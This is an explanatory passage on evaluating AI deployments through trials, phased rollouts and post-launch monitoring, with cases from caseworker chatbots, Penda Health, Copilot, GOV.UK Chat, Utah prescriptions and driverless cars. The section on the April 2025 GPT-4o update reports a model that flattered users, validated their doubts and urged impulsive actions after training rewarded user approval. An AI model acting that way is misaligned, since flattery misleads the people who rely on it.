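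A controlled experiment can measure what people do with AI advice they are shown, but not whether they will seek it out in their daily work. The company Nava studied both questions with a chatbot for nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. They randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without suggestions and 94 to see a suggestion with every question. Instead of using a live chatbot, the researchers wrote correct and incorrect suggestions beforehand and mixed them so that each of the 94 saw a simulated chatbot with an accuracy between 53 and 100 per cent.

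| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Better suggestions helped, but less and less. On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were always correct still got only 65 per cent right, although those without suggestions managed just 22 per cent. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by two-thirds. Since Nava's real chatbot got 85 per cent of the study's questions right, a better model might add only a few points unless caseworkers also learn when to trust it. (With 17 people in the middle group, it isn't certain exactly where the improvement levels off.)

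The 21-point average gain probably overstates the benefit at work, because Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google or other tools. A caseworker with a hard question would normally look it up. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, the control group could use a search engine, and participants who used the chatbots did no better.

The live chatbot then went through a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that about 65 per cent of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time and varied between sites. The pilot had a comparison group, but it wasn't chosen at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The results on whether the chatbot made the work less burdensome were inconclusive,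 because the sample was small and few people answered the final survey.

Nava PBC lists reasons caseworkers stopped using the chatbot or used it less. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others thought they already knew the answer, preferred official websites or worried the rules were out of date. The chatbot also lacked information on local shelters and hotlines. A higher score on the 45 questions would solve few of these problems.

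Low use also makes an effect harder to detect. If the court's software saves 2 minutes but clerks use it in only 65 per cent of hearings, the average saving across all hearings is 1.3 minutes, and the number of cases needed rises from 392 to about 930 per arm. Leaving out the hearings where clerks didn't use the software would bring back the selection problem that randomisation was meant to remove.

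Chen and colleagues report an average improvement in accuracy of 40 per cent as their headline result. This appears to be a relative figure, since 40 per cent of the control group's 49 per cent accuracy is about 20 percentage points. It comes from the experiment with prepared suggestions, not the pilot. A summary of the full report, the Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, adds that the tool reduced learning costs, but Chen and colleagues call that finding inconclusive. Buyers should therefore check which part of a study a figure comes from.

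### Penda Health in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most consultations are with clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and gives advice or a warning without being asked. An early study of about 40,000 visits found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) estimates that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. In a survey, every clinician with the tool said it had improved their care.

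A later randomised trial tested whether patients also did better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report on 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Randomisation was clustered by clinician, with 52 of 103 clinical officers assigned to the tool, because a clinician who used it for one patient might apply what they had learned to the next. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts.

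Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. Randomising clinicians doesn't guarantee that the groups are balanced across clinics, so the adjusted estimate is the better one here.

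The adjusted results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large effect is unlikely but a small benefit is still possible. By the standard formula for two proportions, detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent takes nearly 11,000 patients per arm, even before allowing for clustering, and the trial had fewer than half that number.

It did find better records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes of clinicians with the tool. This agrees with the early study, but notes are an indirect measure of care, and a tool can prompt clinicians to write better notes without changing what happens to the patient. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. When the tool raised its most serious alerts, reviewers rated 92 per cent of its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate,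 but clinicians followed it fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in another 57 per cent. More persuasive alerts might therefore help patients more than a better model, although about 4 per cent of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract. None of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths appeared to be related to it, but the trial had no non-inferiority limit for harm. The researchers themselves warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety, and mention an estimate that detecting modest changes in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

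The tool may still have helped individual patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope and credits the tool with making her refer the infant to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The trial doesn't contradict her, because one such case can't noticeably change a failure rate among thousands of patients, and a heart defect might not cause any measurable failure within 14 days. But Penda can't learn from her story how often the tool helps, or how often it distracts a clinician from the right diagnosis.

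### Reported and measured time savings

Organisations that buy an AI assistant for office work usually hope to save time, and the cheapest way to measure the time saved is to ask users. The UK government did this in several trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams.

The best-known figure, 26 minutes saved per day, comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The experiment gave 20,000 staff licences for three months in late 2024. Towards the end, 7,115 of them chose a range in a survey for the time they saved each day. The evaluators averaged the midpoints of these ranges, counting the highest range as 60 minutes. There was no comparison group, so users had to imagine how long their work would have taken without Copilot. People who had found it useless also had less reason to answer the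 survey.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this by surveying 2,535 staff without licences as well as 1,716 users. The department asked both groups how long they spent on eight routine tasks. It also fixed its analysis beforehand, which made it harder to pick out a favourable result later. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes per day. But licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the estimate depends heavily on how the department adjusted for that. The estimated saving was 10 minutes with no adjustment and 11 after adjusting for job, age and other personal details. It rose to 19 only when the analysis included people's interest in AI, which the survey measured after users had spent months with Copilot. If using Copilot had changed how they remembered their earlier interest,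 this adjustment could have introduced a new bias.

The 19-minute figure is also hard to interpret. It matches the average of the department's estimates for the eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for finding information. If each estimate is a daily saving, the eight add up to 155 minutes a day. Most managers would notice a saving that large, so it seems more likely that people can't accurately report how long they spend on emails.

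The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) compared what users reported with what observers measured. In a diary, 300 users estimated how long each task took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. The evaluators subtracted time spent on outputs that nobody used and on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. For data analysis, this reduced the average saving from 2 hours to 36 minutes. They then watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it, and a second analyst scored the results blind:

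| Task | Saving reported in diaries | Observed time with and without Copilot | Accuracy with and without Copilot (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 36 min | 25:01 and 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | None | 10:47 and 18:30 | 1.5 and 5 |
| Summarising | 48 min | 12:37 and 41:34 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Emails | 12 min | 7:30 and 7:43 | 4.3 and 4 |

Self-reports and observation both showed a large time saving on summaries. Users also reported saving time on data analysis, but the observed Copilot users were slower and made more mistakes. Presentations took less time with Copilot but were so much less accurate that someone would have had to redo them. Users reported saving more time on an email than the whole observed task took, although real emails may take longer than the one in the test.

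With only eleven people, any of these differences might reflect who happened to do which task, and the Department for Business and Trade rightly treats them as supplementary to the diaries. They are still a good reason not to convert diary entries into a budget saving. The department also found no robust evidence that the time saved led to higher productivity, though it hadn't collected much data on this.

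The pilot could have produced more evidence with little extra work. About 30 per cent of its 1,000 licences went to randomly selected staff. Recording how long those people took over ordinary tasks, and doing the same for a random sample of eligible staff who were not selected, would have made it a randomised trial with some 300 people in one arm. Instead, it used the random selection to make its users more representative.

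### When the model changes before the trial ends

Critics often object that such trials test an obsolete product. The Penda trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its results appeared in the summer of 2026, when much stronger models were available. The objection is sound for any claim about what AI can do, but weaker for findings about people, such as that clinicians ignore good advice or that caseworkers forget a tool exists, because a new model doesn't automatically change those habits. To keep their results useful as models change, Gosciak and colleagues designed their experiment so that a deployer can measure a new chatbot's accuracy and look up roughly how much suggestions of that quality helped.

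Trials can also be faster. Penda enrolled its patients in twelve weeks, so most of the delay came afterwards. The court can reuse the randomisation software, timing logs and scoring rule from its first trial to test the next version. At ten hearings a week, each of its 15 clerks would finish 50 hearings in five weeks. That is long enough to measure drafting times and errors, which are known at once, but not appeals against a judgment, which may take a year.

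Alternatively, the court can let the model change during the trial and update the results as data come in. Each month, it compares clerks with the software to clerks without it on the same month's hearings, so the comparison remains fair after an update. It should record which version was in use, because the overall average will mix several versions and the estimate for any one of them will be less precise. It should also not stop the trial as soon as a result looks significant. If it tests at the 5 per cent level on five evenly spaced occasions, software with no effect has about a 14 per cent chance of producing a significant result at least once. A stricter threshold of about 1.6 per cent for each test brings that chance back to 5 per cent.

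For a system that stays in use for years, the deployer can keep a permanent random holdout, a small share of cases that staff always handle without it. Suppose the court handles 400 hearings a week and holds out 5 per cent. It needs about 207 held-out hearings to detect a 2-minute difference, and collecting them takes about ten weeks. That is slow, but the court can repeat the comparison for as long as it uses the software, and so can find out if an update has removed a benefit found in the first trial. Over time, however, clerks may lose practice at typing transcripts from scratch. The software would then look better by comparison, even if the court's transcripts were no better than before it bought the software.

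In medicine, a holdout may mean withholding something that helps patients. After the early Penda study, the company's Robert Korom told Time that "we probably wouldn’t want our clinicians to be completely without this". The later trial weakens that argument because it found no clear benefit to patients, and while the benefit is uncertain, it is reasonable to assign the tool at random. If a benefit becomes clear, Penda could instead compare each new version with the previous one, so that every clinician has some version of the tool. The vendor would need to keep the old model available until the comparison ends.

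## Phased rollouts: widening use step by step

A pilot with a few hundred cases can show whether a system saves time, but it will probably miss a fault that affects one case in a thousand. In a phased rollout, the deployer extends the system to more people or cases in steps and checks the results before each step. A rare fault then harms fewer people than it would after a full launch, and the deployer still has a working alternative.

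### Running a phase

The amount of damage a deployer could repair is a better guide to the size of the first phase than a round percentage. Suppose the court's trial went well, and the court now wants to use the transcription software for all 400 of its weekly hearings. It might start with three clerks and 20 hearings a week, because staff could retype all 20 transcripts from the audio if the software ruined them.

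Before the phase starts, the court writes down what will make it widen, hold or roll back:

| Decision | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Widen | At least 285 of the first 300 transcripts meet the standard, and no error has affected a judge's decision |
| Roll back | An error affects a judge's decision, or three of one week's 20 transcripts fail the check |
| Hold | Anything else, including missing data |

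Holding is the default, so the rollout can't widen just because nobody looked at the results. Someone should check transcripts daily in the first week, when faults in the set-up usually appear, and weekly after that.

The court should also prepare for a rollback. Clerks must still be able to produce a record without the software, and the court should practise the switch once while nothing is wrong. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI evaluation*, a checklist for scaling up from a proof of concept, includes disaster recovery for this reason. Each transcript should also carry the version number of the software that drafted it, because a rollback protects only future hearings and the court has to find the earlier records to correct them.

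### Four ways to widen

A deployer can widen use in four ways, each with its own risks:

| What widens | A next step at the court | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Users | From three clerks to all 15 | Some clerks accept drafts they haven't read |
| Sites | To a second courthouse | The microphones, echo and filing software differ |
| Types of case | From routine hearings to those with an interpreter | The software makes mistakes it never made on easier speech |
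| Freedom from review | From checking every passage to checking a sample | Errors that clerks used to correct reach the record |

If the court widens in two of these ways at once and results get worse, it won't know which change to reverse.

The court needs separate evidence before it reduces review, because doing so removes a safeguard. A year of good signed transcripts shows how well the software and the clerk work together. To predict results without the clerk, the court has to count the errors in the drafts before clerks correct them. If drafts contain ten serious errors a month and clerks catch six, ending review would raise the number of serious errors in the official record from four a month to ten.

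### What a clean phase proves

Suppose the system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of no failure in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 hearings without a serious failure, the court can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a deployer needs about 30,000 uses without a serious failure. A service with 100,000 uses a day reaches that number in 30 days if it sends 1 per cent of them to the new system. The court would need 75 weeks, even if it used the software in every hearing. If one failure occurs in n uses, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the number of uses needed to rule out 1 in 10,000 rises to about 47,000.

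A small phase exposes common faults quickly. If the system fails once in 1,000 uses, the large service will have about one failure a day at 1 per cent exposure, and a 95 per cent chance of at least one within three days. A full launch would cause about 100 failures on the first day.

The 3/n rule holds only if someone notices every failure. If checkers catch only 60 per cent of them, the bound is 5/n, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 50,000 uses. The rule also requires failures to be independent. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. A test with a few cars could not have shown what happens when a large fleet stops at once.

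Testing for very rare failures takes an impractical amount of use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they do no worse than a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a major software update could make the early miles irrelevant.

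Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Even if there had been no deaths, that distance alone could rule out only death rates above 4.9 per 100 million miles, about four and a half times the rate for human drivers.

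More frequent events are easier to test. At the rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers, the same calculation gives 1.6 million miles. But a low rate of minor crashes is evidence about deaths only if the two have similar causes. Where one failure could be catastrophic, a rollout can't establish safety until the system is already widely used, so the deployer also needs other evidence, such as an analysis of how the system could fail, and limits on what the system can do when it fails.

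### Repeated looks

During a rollout, a team may look at the results every day, far more often than the five times that raise a trial's chance of a false alarm to 14 per cent. With 20 looks, the chance is about 25 per cent, because each look gives a chance fluctuation another opportunity to cross the threshold. (Twenty unrelated tests would give 64 per cent, but here each look includes the data from the earlier ones.)

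Sequential rules correct this by spreading the 5 per cent over all the looks. Some use the same threshold each time, like the 1.6 per cent in the court's trial. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts very strict and then relaxes, with thresholds for five looks of about 0.0005, 0.13, 0.84, 2.3 and 4.1 per cent. An early result has to be overwhelming to count, but the last test is nearly as sensitive as an ordinary one. Other versions allow looks at unplanned times, or after every case, but they need more data.

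The court's own rollback rule has the same problem. If 5 per cent of transcripts fail the check, a rate the court accepts, three or more of a week's 20 will still fail in about 7.5 per cent of weeks. Over the 15 weeks of the phase, the chance of at least one needless rollback is 69 per cent. Raising the limit to five failures cuts that chance to about 4 per cent. But if the software began to spoil a quarter of all transcripts, failures would reach that limit in only 59 per cent of weeks, so the court might investigate at four failures and stop at five.

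The amount of evidence required depends on the consequences of each mistake. A false alarm about harm delays the rollout by a week or two, while a false sign of benefit may lead the court to buy software it doesn't need. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence for stopping the rollout than for widening it, and one grave error can justify a pause without any statistical test.

Clean runs can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a service restarts its count after every failure without fixing the cause. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses will then take about 190,000 uses on average to produce a clean run of 30,000, or just over six months at 1,000 uses a day. The service could report that run as proof of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Restarting the count after fixing the cause is reasonable, but the deployer should report the failed runs too.

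### Randomising the order of sites

If several sites will get the system one after another, the deployer can also use the rollout to measure the system's benefit. In a stepped-wedge design, every site starts without the system, and the sites adopt it in random order until all of them have it. This design suits a deployer that can't train everyone at once or doesn't want to deny any site the system permanently.

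In the following invented example, four courthouses start in turn. The software saves two minutes per hearing, but drafting times are also falling by a minute a month because hearings are getting shorter. Bold figures are average minutes with the software:

| Courthouse | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | **37** | **36** | **35** | **34** |
| B | 40 | 39 | **36** | **35** | **34** |
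| C | 40 | 39 | 38 | **35** | **34** |
| D | 40 | 39 | 38 | 37 | **34** |

The bold figures average 35 minutes and the others 39, an apparent saving of four minutes. This is twice the true saving, because most of the bold figures come from later months, when hearings were shorter. Comparing courthouses within the same month gives the correct two minutes. Real courthouses also differ from one another, so the usual analysis estimates one effect for each site, one for each month and one for the system. Its estimate can still be wrong if the benefit grows as clerks gain experience, unless it allows for the time since each site started using the system.

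Four sites are too few for a firm conclusion. They can start in only 24 orders, so even if the software had no effect, the order most favourable to it would still come up by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Eight courthouses starting in pairs can do so in 2,520 orders.

A stepped-wedge design also needs a timetable, which a gate may interrupt. The court can use both by stopping the rollout at any step if it finds harm, but waiting until the end to judge time savings. If managers speed up or slow down the rollout in response to early savings, the sites' start dates are no longer random.

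### The ChatGPT update that passed its gates

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks before release.

The model had done well on fixed test sets. In a small A/B test, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, users seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed these warnings.

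The results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model in training, and the A/B test judged the result by the same kind of rating. A model trained to please people will tend to do well on a test of whether they are pleased, so a larger A/B test would only have measured the wrong thing more precisely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's rules for model behaviour had an entire section against sycophancy. But OpenAI had not made meeting that standard a condition for launch.

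By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback was fairly quick, taking about 24 hours, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The release had gone from a small test to everyone in two days, without a longer phase in which complaints could accumulate while most people still had the old version.

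OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B results are good. It also planned to test for sycophancy and to try some updates with volunteers first. Blocking launches addresses the failure most directly, since volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as other users do. A written rule for unexplained warnings would strengthen this commitment. For example, if two expert testers object, the launch would wait until someone finds out why.

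### GOV.UK Chat's successive trials

The Government Digital Service (GDS) took much longer to release GOV.UK Chat, which uses the UK government's online guidance to answer questions. Nearly 70 per cent of users found the 2023 prototype useful, but GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy and safety needed work. GDS therefore didn't treat user approval as sufficient.

A web-based pilot followed in 2024, and ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* describes a trial for small businesses. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two public pilots over 18 months, and that GDS measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and trust. Accuracy rose from an early 76 per cent to 90 per cent, according to Public Sector Network's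 *The model is not the service*. The chatbot answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope and took 10.7 seconds on average. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* presents this delay as a trade-off for accuracy.

GDS launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. The app had 563,000 registered users, who had to opt in to the chatbot, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. GDS had switched from OpenAI's technology to Anthropic's Claude during development, so results from the earliest versions are weak evidence of how the launched version performs.

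The planned next step, to the whole website, is far larger because the site has more than 11 million users a week. GDS's reviewers read over 1,000 questions and answers by hand during the pilots, enough to estimate accuracy to within about two percentage points but not to rule out rare, dangerous advice. Even if none of 1,000 answers had been dangerous, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean 33,000 dangerous answers a week if each user asked one question. The app phase can narrow this range if GDS keeps checking answers. Outside tests also help. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tried common tax questions in May 2026, and its *New GOV.UK chatbot* reports mixed results.

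### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's rollout reduces review as cases accumulate. The company Doctronic has an AI system that questions patients about a medicine they already take and decides whether to renew the prescription. Its agreement with the state, signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
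| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10 per cent of renewals each month |

The schedule comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Physician review in phase 1 protects patients and produces evidence. In phase 2 it still produces evidence, but the patient may have taken the medicine by the time a physician finds a mistake. The agreement names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no passing thresholds. The move to the next phase therefore depends more clearly on the number of patients than on their results, although the state can end the agreement at any time.

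By the 3/n rule, finding no dangerous renewals among 250 patients would rule out only rates above 1.2 per cent. The patients would also be spread over 191 drugs, some of them blood thinners, so many drugs might have had one patient or none. Some press reports give the figure as 250 for each class of drug, which would be a much better test, but the agreement counts patients overall. Sources also differ on phase 2. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10 per cent of cases. With 1,000 patients, that would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000, and finding no dangerous renewals would rule out only rates above 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

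In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time, but this figure is generous because a second opinion could only add approvals. The system passed the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who considered it overcautious in 31 per cent of them. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. This is a sensible baseline, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that physicians share.

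The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason is convincing for phase 1 but doesn't justify phase 2. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review becomes occasional as the phases advance. Bressman (2026) objects in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that companies set their own benchmarks and deploy first, promising to study performance later.

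Utah has moved cautiously with Doctronic. Seven months in, the system was still in phase 1, and the state had removed one drug from the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state approved another company's system to write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review. Doctronic's results are weak support for that step, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis when a prescription is renewed.

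### California's permits for driverless cars

California makes manufacturers of driverless cars pass through three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe. The earlier rules had no such mileage requirements. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state utilities commission's separate requirements, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty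 Deployment* (2026).

Fifty thousand miles is very little statistical evidence. A car with ten times the human crash rate given in *Driving to Safety* would still have a 39 per cent chance of covering that distance without a crash. The mileage can expose an immature system, but most of the evidence for safety has to come from the safety case and from what happens after each permit is issued.

The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows why rollback needs intermediate steps. In August 2023, the utilities commission allowed Cruise to expand its commercial service to all hours. Within days, its cars blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the fleet. On 2 October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car,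 which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit to operate without a driver after claims that the company had paused video of the incident before the dragging, and Cruise never regained the permit.

Under the new rules, the DMV can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the car, and it can lift the restriction when data show that the company has fixed the problem. The DMV is therefore more likely to act early, since a regulator may hesitate to close a whole service over a few blocked streets. Companies must also report when a driverless car gets stuck in traffic. The DMV had previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, so it could easily overlook them when deciding on permits, even though San Francisco's transport authority had complained about the problem since January 2023.

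### Unrepresentative early users

The first people to use a system often differ from those who get it later. GOV.UK Chat's first app users had installed the app, signed in and opted in. Doctronic's patients have to pass an online identity check and photograph a prescription label or pill bottle, so the results exclude anyone who can't do this. The bias matters less if later users also choose the system. It matters most when a deployer moves from volunteers to people who have no choice, as the court would if it required all its clerks to use the software.

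A large total number of uses can hide how few came from a particular group. If 30,000 uses without a failure include only 300 by people with limited English, the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. The deployer should therefore set a minimum number of cases for each group that might fare worse, and widen only to groups that have reached it.

Choosing the first users at random from everyone who will eventually get the system removes the bias, but it exposes vulnerable people when the deployer knows least about how the system performs. It is better to start with easy cases, then add a small, closely supervised sample of difficult ones before extending the system to everyone. The court would include some interpreted hearings in its second phase and have a clerk check every passage in them.

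### Pressure to widen

With each phase, it becomes harder to decide impartially whether to continue. Staff have learned the new system, managers may have announced a launch date, and stopping would mean admitting a mistake. OpenAI's decision shows how easily people can give good numbers more weight than a vague warning. But organisations can keep to their gates under pressure. Doctronic spent at least seven months in its first phase, and GDS ran several trials before it put its chatbot in the app.

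The criteria help only if ignoring them takes some effort. The court can make permission for each phase expire on a fixed date, so that the software goes back to its previous, more limited use unless someone signs an extension. The person who signs should not be the manager who promised the savings. If the court changes a criterion during a phase, it should record the old one, the new one and the results it had already seen.

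Holding a rollout at its current stage also delays its benefits. If the software saves two minutes per hearing, the court misses out on saving about 51 hours of clerks' time every four weeks that it uses the software for 20 hearings a week instead of 400. That delay is worth accepting to avoid a false record in a criminal case, but holding for another year after the software has met every criterion is hard to justify.

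## Quality assurance after launch

Once the court uses the software for all 400 of its weekly hearings, it has passed the last gate, and nobody has to check the results before use continues. Quality assurance makes checking a routine. The court samples live outputs, grades them, compares the results with a standard, looks for the causes of any shortfall, corrects them and tests again. (For some systems, the law requires such monitoring.)

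### The cycle of checks

Each week, the court could draw one random one-minute passage from each of the week's 400 hearings. Drawing 20 passages from each of 20 hearings would provide much less information. A grader who knows the law compares the signed version of each passage with the audio, notes any error that changes the meaning, and then checks the software's draft. The court needs both results because clerks can keep the signed record accurate for a while by working harder as the drafts get worse.

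Suppose 4 per cent of signed passages normally contain such an error, and one week the figure is 7.5 per cent, or 30 passages. The court sorts the 30 by courtroom, clerk, type of hearing and software version. If 16 of them come from one courtroom where someone moved the microphone on Monday, the move is a probable cause. Putting the microphone back protects later hearings. Staff also have to recheck the rest of that courtroom's transcripts since Monday, because the sample covered only one minute of each hearing. For the next two weeks, they grade extra passages from the courtroom to confirm that the errors have stopped.

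The court should add the failed passages to the cases it uses for tuning, so that staff notice if a later version fails on them again. It should keep them out of the benchmark's final set, because that set would no longer represent ordinary hearings if staff kept adding known failures.

Some organisations monitor a system without deciding what to do about the results. Rao and colleagues quote a participant in one of NIST's 2025 workshops who found it unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. The court should decide in advance who investigates, how soon, and who may switch the software off.

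### Six categories of monitoring

The workshops and a review of 87 papers were the basis for NIST's report on monitoring, NIST AI 800-4. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, here with examples from the court:

| Category | Question | Example at the court |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of passages with an error that changes the meaning |
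| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed uploads, waiting time for a draft |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Share of wrong passages that clerks accept |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to open sealed recordings |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Signatures on transcripts, deletion of old recordings |
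| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether errors harm speakers of one dialect more than others |

A deployer can use the list to find what it has overlooked. Operational data are the easiest to collect because the software logs them automatically, but a system can run without interruption and still produce bad transcripts.

The report mainly documents problems rather than solving them. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring methods and have no good way to share information about incidents. They often have no verified correct answers to compare outputs with, and they struggle to set thresholds, detect drift and combine logs from different parts of a system. The longest list of problems concerns human factors, including how users' behaviour changes as they get used to a system. Human factors also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of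 the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. Some AI use is not monitored at all because staff use AI services through their personal accounts.

NIST also lists open questions, such as how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks. These questions have no general answer, but a deployer can calculate how quickly a given number of checks would reveal a fault.

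### Control charts

The weekly error rate will vary even if nothing has changed, so the court has to decide which increases to investigate. A control chart plots each week's rate against limits calculated from a stable period. With p for the normal error rate and n for the number of outputs checked, the usual upper limit is three standard errors above p:

p + 3√(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.04 + 3√(0.04 × 0.96 / 400) ≈ 0.069.

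The court therefore investigates when the rate exceeds 6.9 per cent, which means 28 or more errors in 400 passages. If the true rate stays at 4 per cent, chance alone will push a week's rate above this limit about once every 290 weeks, or every five to six years. A week below the lower limit of 1.1 per cent also deserves attention, because the software may have improved or the graders may have stopped listening closely.

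The chart detects large changes quickly. If the true error rate doubles to 8 per cent, the court has about a 79 per cent chance of an alarm in the first week. If it rises to 6 per cent, the chance is only about 23 per cent each week, so an alarm takes more than four weeks on average. A second chart that pools four weeks, or 1,600 passages, has an upper limit of about 5.5 per cent. After four weeks at the 6 per cent rate, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of giving an alarm.

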